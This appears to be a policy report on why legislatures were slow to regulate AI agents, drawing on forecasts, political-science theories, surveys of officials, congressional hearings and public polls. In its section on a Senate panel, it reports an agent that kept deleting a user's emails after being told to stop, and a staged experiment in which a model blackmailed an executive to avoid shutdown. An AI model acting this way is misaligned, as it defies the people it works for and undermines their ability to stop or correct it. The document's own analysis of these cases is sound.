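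Fithian's objection to reading the chart as steady progress matters less here, because the irregular stretch he found lies below 30 minutes. A bigger concern is that ordinary work may not follow the same trend. According to Naam, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If he is right, the European delay will matter less for agents in real workplaces than the table suggests.

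The pacing problem implies that legal definitions of agents will be out of date before they take effect, and that this will affect statutes more than guidance, which an agency can revise in weeks. The theory does not easily explain why legislatures sometimes act very fast. The US Congress passed the long and complicated Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some questions about agents also change slowly, such as who should pay when an agent wrongly refuses a refund. If governments are just as late in answering those, the speed of the technology is probably not the cause of the delay.

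### Forecasters misjudged the speed too

Governments can plan for a fast technology only if they know how fast it is moving. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "within six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

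Some of the forecasting errors were large. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

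He attributes his mistakes partly to often guessing halfway between the old trend and the new one, which seemed sensible in early 2025 because nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last. The new trend continued. He also misread small gains. On the curves that AI benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible.

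People who measure agents professionally made similar errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly 12 hours, though Cotra did not take that figure literally because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

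Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A legislature that had planned around the scenario would have prepared too early, but one that had relied on the survey of researchers would have been late by much more.

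Experts also underestimated agents in 2025, so the same mistake by politicians needs no special explanation such as technical ignorance. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Finance ministers and legislators watch those figures, which showed little sign of the progress in laboratories. If misjudging the speed of progress is a main cause of delay, we would expect governments to act faster as forecasts improve. If they know how fast agents are improving and still wait, the cause must be political.

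### Focusing events

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely separate processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. Elections, public moods and changes of personnel alter what politicians are willing to do. A law becomes likely when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have already done something.

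A disaster can open a window for new policy. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied such "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and visibly harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, drawing on existing bills. Birkland found that hurricanes led to less new policy than earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had proposals ready when an earthquake struck, while hurricanes had no comparable group of experts pressing for change.

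The theory implies that an incident involving agents will bring a burst of attention that will fade within months unless somebody has already drafted a workable bill and enough legislators want it. The agent incidents of July and August 2026 are a first test. A major law on agents that passed without any preceding harm would count against the theory.

The kind of harm that comes first also affects how soon governments act. A month of wrongly refused refunds is unlikely to get much news coverage, because it has no single date and there is little to film. An agent that copies itself to an outside computer may leave traces only in its developer's logs, which the developer can keep private. A criminal who uses agents to shut down a hospital network makes the news that evening. Laws are therefore likely to address misuse sooner than loss of control, even if loss of control is the greater danger.

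The theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because one can explain any law's passage by political will and any failure by its absence. To test it fairly, researchers have to measure support before the event, for example by counting a bill's sponsors. Relying on focusing events is also a practical problem, since the residents of Alaska could press for better rules after the spill, but no one would be able to legislate after the catastrophe Cohen describes.

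### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to defend their own interests because each member receives the benefit whether or not they help to win it, so most leave the work to others. Small groups do better because each member has more at stake and can see who is not contributing.

A simplified version of the argument compares what an effort costs with what it can bring. Someone who cares only about the payoff will lobby when

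p × v > c

where *v* is what they stand to gain or lose, *p* is how much their effort changes the chance of getting their way, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Imagine a rule on agents that costs five companies $200 million each and saves 300 million people $10 each. Society gains $3 billion and loses $1 billion, so the rule is a good one. If a company can raise the chance of blocking it by one percentage point with a $1 million campaign, the campaign has an expected value of $2 million and is worth paying for. A citizen who spends an evening writing to her representative can gain at most $10, even if her letter decides the matter.

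Olson's problem remains even when a rule would prevent a catastrophe, because one person can do so little to affect the result. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a rule that removed a 1% chance of death for everyone would be worth more than $100,000 to each person. But if one citizen's effort raised the chance that the rule is adopted by one in a million, her expected gain would be only about ten cents.

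Such rules do pass, however. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread widely. He called policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits "entrepreneurial politics", because their success depends on someone who can rouse a public that would otherwise stay unorganised. The standard example is Ralph Nader, whose attacks on the car industry helped bring about the US car safety law of 1966. Nader also benefited from a scandal when General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him.

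Applied to agents, this account implies that developers will outspend supporters of regulation and have the most success influencing the technical drafting after a law has passed, when few voters are paying attention. The account would be less convincing if the largest developers pressed for strict rules themselves, or if supporters matched them in money and organisation and the rules still failed. Opposition may also spread beyond a handful of companies once thousands of ordinary businesses rely on agents, because restrictions would then hurt them too.

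### When delay helps

Governments can also do damage by acting early, although all of these theories can make lateness look like a failure. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and broke up roads. Light petrol cars arrived some twenty years later and fell under the same law, although Parliament had by then dropped the flag and kept the walker. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. Historians disagree about how much the law held back British carmakers. A statute that defined agents by the chatbots of 2023 could make the same mistake of regulating a new technology with rules designed for an older one.

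Leaded petrol shows the opposite error. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. Public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public more slowly. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, which officials then left largely to the industry. Refineries and engine makers came to depend on lead, and federal limits began only in the 1970s. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Collingridge used leaded petrol as a case study in how a technology becomes entrenched. Ignorance explains only part of the delay, because scientists warned of the danger at the start.

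Whether a mistake can be reversed is a better guide to when to regulate than a general preference for early or late rules. British drivers had much the same cars as everyone else once Parliament repealed its speed limit, but nothing could undo the lead exposure of two generations of children. Delay matters little when a government can correct the harm afterwards and uses the time to learn. The American government failed to use the time after 1926 to learn.

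Collingridge drew a similar lesson. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and advised people who decide in ignorance to prefer choices they can reverse. For the returns desk, that would mean keeping a few employees who can still do the work by hand. While it waits for better evidence, a legislature could likewise require operators to keep logs and a working way to stop their agents, and could have the requirement lapse on a set date unless it votes to renew it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that scholars cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments in depth.

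## What officials know and believe, from surveys and public statements

Officials might be slow to regulate agents because they do not see the danger, or because they see it but lack the means to act or have other priorities. Surveys and public statements help tell these explanations apart. In the United States, they show a wide gap between national security specialists and Congress. Most of the specialists in a 2026 survey saw a real chance of AI escaping human control within ten years, while only about 20 members of Congress had publicly taken very advanced AI seriously.

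### What security practitioners believe

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these practitioners, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies.

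IST asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or higher. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so fairly few respondents gave an answer near the median.

Many respondents must also have had something milder than a catastrophe in mind, because only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, a much longer period. In written comments, several described loss of control as a gradual decline in oversight, in which nobody knows what the organisation has handed to AI anymore and staff forget how to do the work. A shop whose agent had run the returns desk for three years could fit that description even if the agent never did anything hostile.

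Respondents disagreed about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. IST then compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk. Its headline result is that 61% put the risk at or above their limit, but that is only 34 people, because just 56 gave concrete answers to both questions. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that most respondents thought the risk exceeded their limit, which the 45% figure does not support.

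The most direct questions about agents were in an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered. They rated how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said that it depends entirely on implementation. If they are right, rules about how companies build and run agents could determine whether operators can regain control.

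Of the same 42 people, 92% believed that existing agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% believed that they could match human experts at particular cyber tasks. Since 85% also wanted oversight in place before systems reached such capabilities, many of them must have thought that governments had already missed the chance to do this. Across the whole sample, just 10% wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Two thirds favoured a ban on autonomous cyber operations.

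Respondents had little confidence in institutions. When they named the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% laws and regulations, and 38% coordination between government and companies. Those who wrote comments broadly agreed that the government had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. They also said it lacked the staff to test AI systems itself, and so had to rely on companies' descriptions of their own products. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. The comments were optional, and IST gives no count for most of them, so it is unclear how common each complaint was.

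The group worried more about misuse of AI than about losing control of it. Asked to rank threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding decisions to AI. This ordering fits the expectation that governments will address misuse before loss of control. Respondents also trusted testing more than any other safeguard against catastrophe, and about three quarters rated its effectiveness four or five out of five. If Cohen's argument about long-term planning agents is right, testing is the safeguard most likely to fail against them. Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI of human-level ability, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

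### How far the survey can be trusted

IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. It did not try to draw a representative sample, and people who already cared about AI were more likely to be invited and to accept. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The 87% with government service include former officials, who may speak more freely than current ones but no longer make government decisions.

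If nearly all 111 respondents answered the question on human control, about 97 of them put the probability at 10% or higher. If everyone who did not complete the survey would have given a lower figure, the share would fall from 87% to 97 out of 350, or about 28%. That assumption is extreme, and the true share among the people IST invited is probably well above 28%, but it can't be determined from the survey. The result on acceptable risk is even less certain, because the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction even if the 56 people had been a random sample.

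The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. IST says the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Such funding could influence which questions people received and who wanted to take part, but it does not change what they answered.

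Not all the respondents were alarmed, however. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. One wrote that leaders had "focused too much on the risk". Some thought current models were too unreliable for security work, and others thought forecasts of human-level AI were no use for making policy.

Some of the publicity overstated the survey's results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch event, one of the survey's authors called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half of the respondents thought this more likely not to happen.

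IST began collecting these answers soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, and stopped six days before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems. The survey therefore doesn't capture what practitioners think now, but it shows that doubts about controlling agents were common among specialists before the incidents, so those doubts did not come from hindsight.

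### Local officials and congressional aides

Officials who do not work on AI feel much less confident about the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects by 2100. In 2022, about as many expected good effects as bad ones, but in 2023, 55% expected bad effects and 22% expected good ones.

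Only 30% of the local officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. They worried about the technology of the time, with large majorities expecting more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). The published findings include nothing on agents. The results are more than three years old, but they suggest that support for regulation can grow quickly even when officials have little understanding of what to regulate.

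Congressional aides, who draft most federal legislation, also want rules. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reported that 57% of aides in a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey favoured a combination of federal and state regulation, while 37% wanted federal regulation only. Aides to Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported the same result on 3 February and noted that there are 12,000 congressional aides in total. Neither gives the number who responded to the survey.

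In another question from the same pollster, a clear majority of aides said that the government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI, though the exact share is uncertain. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* explains that the reported 86% is the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, which ignores how many of each took part. The true overall figure would have to lie between the 88% and 94% reported for the two age groups.

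In a far larger survey, Penta Group asked 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about their own use of AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that six in ten used it every day, and that 27% said it informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Someone who uses a chatbot daily to prepare briefings learns what chatbots get wrong, but learns much less about AI agents that work alone for a week.

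| Survey | Who answered | When | Questions about agents in the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Regaining control, current cyber skills, how much autonomy to develop |
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and 504 local elected officials | 2022 and 2023 | None |
| HillFaith | Congressional aides, number not given | Reported by February 2026 | None |
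| Axios | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | 2026 | None |

Only the IST survey included questions about agents, and its most specific questions went to 42 people. The other three show that officials wanted AI regulated, but those officials may have been thinking only of issues such as deepfakes or data privacy. All four surveys are American, so they cannot explain delays in London or Brussels.

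### What members of Congress have said

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys, but they often speak in public. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to collect every member's statements about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The author used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for the statements, then used GPT-4o to score each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The project cost about $300 and, judging by the models used, probably dates from around the start of 2026.

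Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members, or about 4%, took AGI seriously. The post names 21 and describes seven of them as worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. The other 14 had some concern about safety, though the post hedges on several of them. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, although most of the members with the strongest fears for humanity were Democrats.

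Some of the 14 know the subject well. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Ted Lieu of California, who has a computer science degree, said in July 2025, "We are now entering the era of AI agents". The author could not imagine most members of Congress saying this.

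The method is cheap and covers everyone, but it is noisy because language models often give inconsistent scores on open-ended scales. To reduce this noise, the author averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The author also checked many quotations and found at least one small mistake. Nobody systematically compared the scores with those of human readers, and none of the three scales measured views on agents. A web search that finds no statement also does not prove that a member made none, especially if the member is new or speaks mostly at local events.

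Statements are also a weak guide to what politicians will do. A reader who works in policy commented on the post that members can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Other members do more than their statements suggest. The post describes Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about China and not about safety, yet in March 2026 she introduced a bill to limit the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic spying and nuclear weapons. Beyer backed a bipartisan bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. At least two of the members who took advanced AI seriously had thus supported legislation, but the bills covered military uses of AI, not the agents that companies sell.

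### Two discussions in April 2026

Two Capitol Hill events, held 13 days apart and devoted entirely to AI, show which issues members raised. On 16 April, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) listed growth, productivity and AI dominance in defence as topics for discussion.

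The members raised a wide range of concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. James Walkinshaw asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. John McGuire feared that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it. Many were alarmed by Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking skills.

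The news report does not mention agents, although a transcript might. Two of the worries were related to agents, however. A model that breaks into a bank by itself is working as an agent, and McGuire asked about a machine overriding a human decision, though he was concerned that the machine would be too scrupulous. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, came closest to asking about loss of control when he asked the experts whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

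Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should fund serious research on AI safety. He gave an economic reason for not wanting to slow the technology down in his prepared remarks, Atkinson (2026), *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, where he estimated that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make the American economy 22% larger by 2045.

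The second event dealt directly with loss of control. On 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a livestreamed panel at the Capitol with two researchers from North America, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, and two from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It was Sanders's own event, not a committee hearing, so no legislation depended on it. All four speakers had long warned about AI, and Tegmark co-founded the institute that funded the IST survey.

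In *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, a transcript of the event, Sanders asked how AI could escape human control. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, replied that the danger came from agents and not, as he thought people commonly assumed, from chatbots. Companies were trying to build systems that would act for long periods without oversight. Developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend, and one with slightly wrong goals might resist being shut down.

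He gave a small example in which a researcher at Meta asked an agent to tidy her inbox and it began deleting her emails. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on. By the definitions used earlier, this was closer to an accident than to full loss of control, since an owner can still cut off an agent's access to an inbox. But it shows that telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Tegmark added an experiment in which an AI system learned from a company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The system threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. Researchers had set up the situation, so it shows what a model may do under pressure but is little evidence of how often agents behave this way.

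Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, was asked a similar question about the whole world and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem (technology develops faster than regulation) and tension between the great powers. The last two would remain even if every official understood agents perfectly.

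### Whether other subjects crowded out agents

Legislators have limited time, and "AI" covers many subjects. One observer told Axios' *AI+ Government* that Congress had made AI "the bucket where everything gets dumped", from jobs and national security to children's safety online, and he thought this led to a lot of activity but few decisions. Early in 2026, another edition of *AI+ Government* reported that many Democrats in Congress saw AI and the cost of living as a winning combination for the midterm elections, with proposals on data centres and algorithmic pricing.

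Committee hearings also focused on other priorities. A Senate Commerce subcommittee called its hearing of 3 March "Less Hype, More Help". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, the session deliberately turned from doomsday scenarios to uses in health care and manufacturing. At its June hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee promised innovation, affordability and "American Dominance". New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) reports that the hearing focused mainly on China and that senators discussed tighter controls on chip exports.

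Krueger explained the point about agents clearly, at an event devoted to loss of control, but two news reports on the event left it out. The discussion also covered children's mental health, and Tegmark spoke about a mother whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with an AI companion. Broadband Breakfast reported that story and the argument over China, but did not mention agents. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) did not mention them either, and concentrated on the senator's break with both parties over China. People who relied on these two reports would have learned that scientists feared AI, but not which kind of AI they feared most. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary and a prominent investor had criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists before the panel had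 even met.

Hearings on other subjects can also bring agents into the debate. Two hearings about China included warnings about control of AI that Congress might not otherwise have heard. At a House hearing on why the United States must lead China in AI, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI that had "broken loose from human control". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi saw progress in that hearing despite what he called too much obsession with beating China. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2024 workshop report on agents, testified on 22 April 2026 at a Senate hearing that was about Chinese theft of American innovation, according to her research centre (CSET, 2026). A week later Sanders quoted her telling the Senate that AI companies did not know whether they could control the machines they were building.

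Concern for children can work in the same way. Tegmark also argued that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as makers of drugs and cars do. Without such standards, he said, companies could sell products ranging from AI girlfriends for ten-year-olds to a superintelligence they could not control. Such a requirement would also cover agents, unlike a rule limited to companion chatbots for children.

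The evidence here, a handful of events and news reports, supports the conclusion that members usually thought of AI as something that produces words and images, or as a contest with China. Members with the first view ask whether the output is false, indecent or private, while those with the second ask who is ahead. Neither group has much reason to ask what an agent can access, how long it runs between checks, or who can stop it. This evidence doesn't prove that other AI subjects crowded out agents. That would require showing that attention to agents fell when attention to other AI subjects rose, for example by counting questions at hearings over several years.

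### Knowledge, means and priorities

The laws Congress did pass fit this pattern. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026), by a computer scientist who had advised Senator Mark Kelly, lists federal legislation on AI. Most of it funded research or directed agencies to try out AI. The clearest new limit on private conduct was the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. Unlike a long-horizon agent that might one day escape, these deepfakes have identifiable victims and a simple remedy, so even a well-informed Congress might have dealt with them first.

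Congress also has too few people who could explain the difference. Noveck (2025) told a House committee in written testimony that committee staffs were about 40% smaller than in 1980. Expert staff at the three agencies that do research, audits and cost estimates for Congress had fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to federal agencies when a statute is unclear, which left more of the technical detail to congressional offices. Those offices want help, but Wagstaff counted only 36 science fellows for about 90 openings in Congress.

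Officials can therefore lack knowledge because they lack resources. A legislator whose staff don't understand agents will probably not ask about them, and a government that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word for what it does. Many respondents to the IST survey complained of this. More briefings alone would not help much, because officials still couldn't check what they were told.

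Knowing about a risk doesn't guarantee action either, because people who want regulation can disagree about its form. In the cybersecurity section of the IST survey, 93% of respondents wanted some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks, but 36% preferred federal minimum rules with additions for each industry, 31% preferred separate standards for each industry, and 26% preferred a single set of federal requirements. This split is a serious handicap if Kingdon was right that windows for new policy close quickly, since supporters without an agreed bill may spend the window arguing with each other.

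In a 2024 survey of Capitol Hill, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 43% for a bill on competition with China. Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of the House, told the April roundtable, "I don't have faith in this institution", and said he feared that the house would be on fire in ten years. Such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since staff with little time will not spend months on a bill they expect to fail.

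Some officials knew about the risk and chose to accept it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. These officials had heard of the problem Krueger described and judged falling behind to be the greater danger. Better information about agents would not necessarily change that judgement.

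Lack of knowledge is thus a good explanation for the silence of most members of Congress, but it doesn't explain the security agencies' conduct well. Most of the specialists IST surveyed saw the danger, but they worked in or near the executive branch, which answers to a president who had prioritized removing barriers to AI over new restrictions. Legislators could have written binding rules, but few had shown much interest in agents. At the survey's launch, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute advised looking for things the executive branch could do under its existing powers, since Congress was slow, and lately slower than usual.

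## What the public knows and wants, from polls and survey experiments

Months before the agent incidents of July and August 2026, polls found that large majorities of Americans wanted rules for AI, so Congress's inaction on AI agents needs explaining. There is much less evidence that people know what an agent is, or that many of them vote on the issue. Someone can be unfamiliar with agents, favour strict rules when a pollster asks, and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

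### Whether people have heard of agents

The pollsters Quinnipiac University, the AI Policy Institute and AP-NORC (a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC) published detailed results on AI between June and October 2026. Only Quinnipiac's main results mentioned agents by name. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 33% of Americans were more concerned about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity", 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 12% had no opinion. The national security practitioners in the IST survey also worried more about misuse than about losing control.

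Quinnipiac's question measures which danger people fear more, and its wording practically explains what an agent is, so respondents could answer it without having heard the term. To measure awareness, a pollster would have to ask whether people had heard of AI agents, or whether they could tell an agent that runs a returns desk from a chatbot that answers questions about returns. Pollsters tend to ask about things they expect people to recognise, so the absence of such questions is weak evidence that agents were not yet a familiar idea.

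One voter's comments suggest that people may instead have in mind lost jobs and machines from films. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He described them running up and down the interstate day and night. When he turned to machines that harm people, he mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

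Many people also seem to know little about AI policy. In mid-September, *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned sheet of poll results, reported that 29% of 1,007 likely voters were not sure whether they approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy. Only 2% were unsure about his performance overall. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved, so almost everyone gave an opinion. The samples differed, but the gap more likely arose because the first poll made it easy to answer "not sure". If so, perhaps a quarter of the public will give an opinion on AI policy that they did not have before the interview.

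### Support for rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, a few weeks before the first agent incident. Asked to choose between two approaches to the most advanced AI, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards and 8% preferred no regulation. The other 14% were not sure.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for the result it reports in *New Polling* (2026), where it describes its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI. It also has a sister organisation that does advocacy. The poll question made the option for standards easier to choose, because that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control, while the option for no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Respondents came from online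 panels that people sign up for themselves, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for how such volunteers may differ from other voters.

But pollsters with no such campaign found much the same. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. AP-NORC, which draws its panel at random from American households, surveyed 2,140 adults in September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is the closest any of these polls came to a neutral question about loss of control.

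"Guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary standard to a licence. Quinnipiac asked more specifically whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for many of them a slowdown would be a benefit, and a yes doesn't show that they would give up something they value for safety. A better question would mention a loss they would mind, such as a service staying expensive or a medicine arriving later.

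Few people want to stop AI altogether. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The public's priorities also differ from those of Congress, whose hearings often focused on China. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while far more said the same of human control and protecting workers. Preemption was unpopular. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

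### Who supports rules, and whom they trust

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to study who supports AI regulation, including mild measures, such as slowing development, and strong ones, such as banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both kinds. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

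These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show that alarming people would make them want regulation. For example, someone who dislikes large companies might both call AI risky and favour regulating it. Still, the link with trust in government is a reason to doubt that fear of AI will easily lead to support for a particular law, because voters may want protection but doubt that Congress can provide it.

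The public has little faith in either party on AI. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither, eight points above the next highest figure, for reducing corruption. Another 26% chose Democrats and 19% chose Republicans. Two weeks earlier, AP-NORC had found that 39% trusted neither party on AI, with more people than in the ABC poll trusting both equally. "Neither" was easily the most common answer in both polls.

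### How the question changes the answer

In two of its questions, the AI Policy Institute offered voters a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their side.

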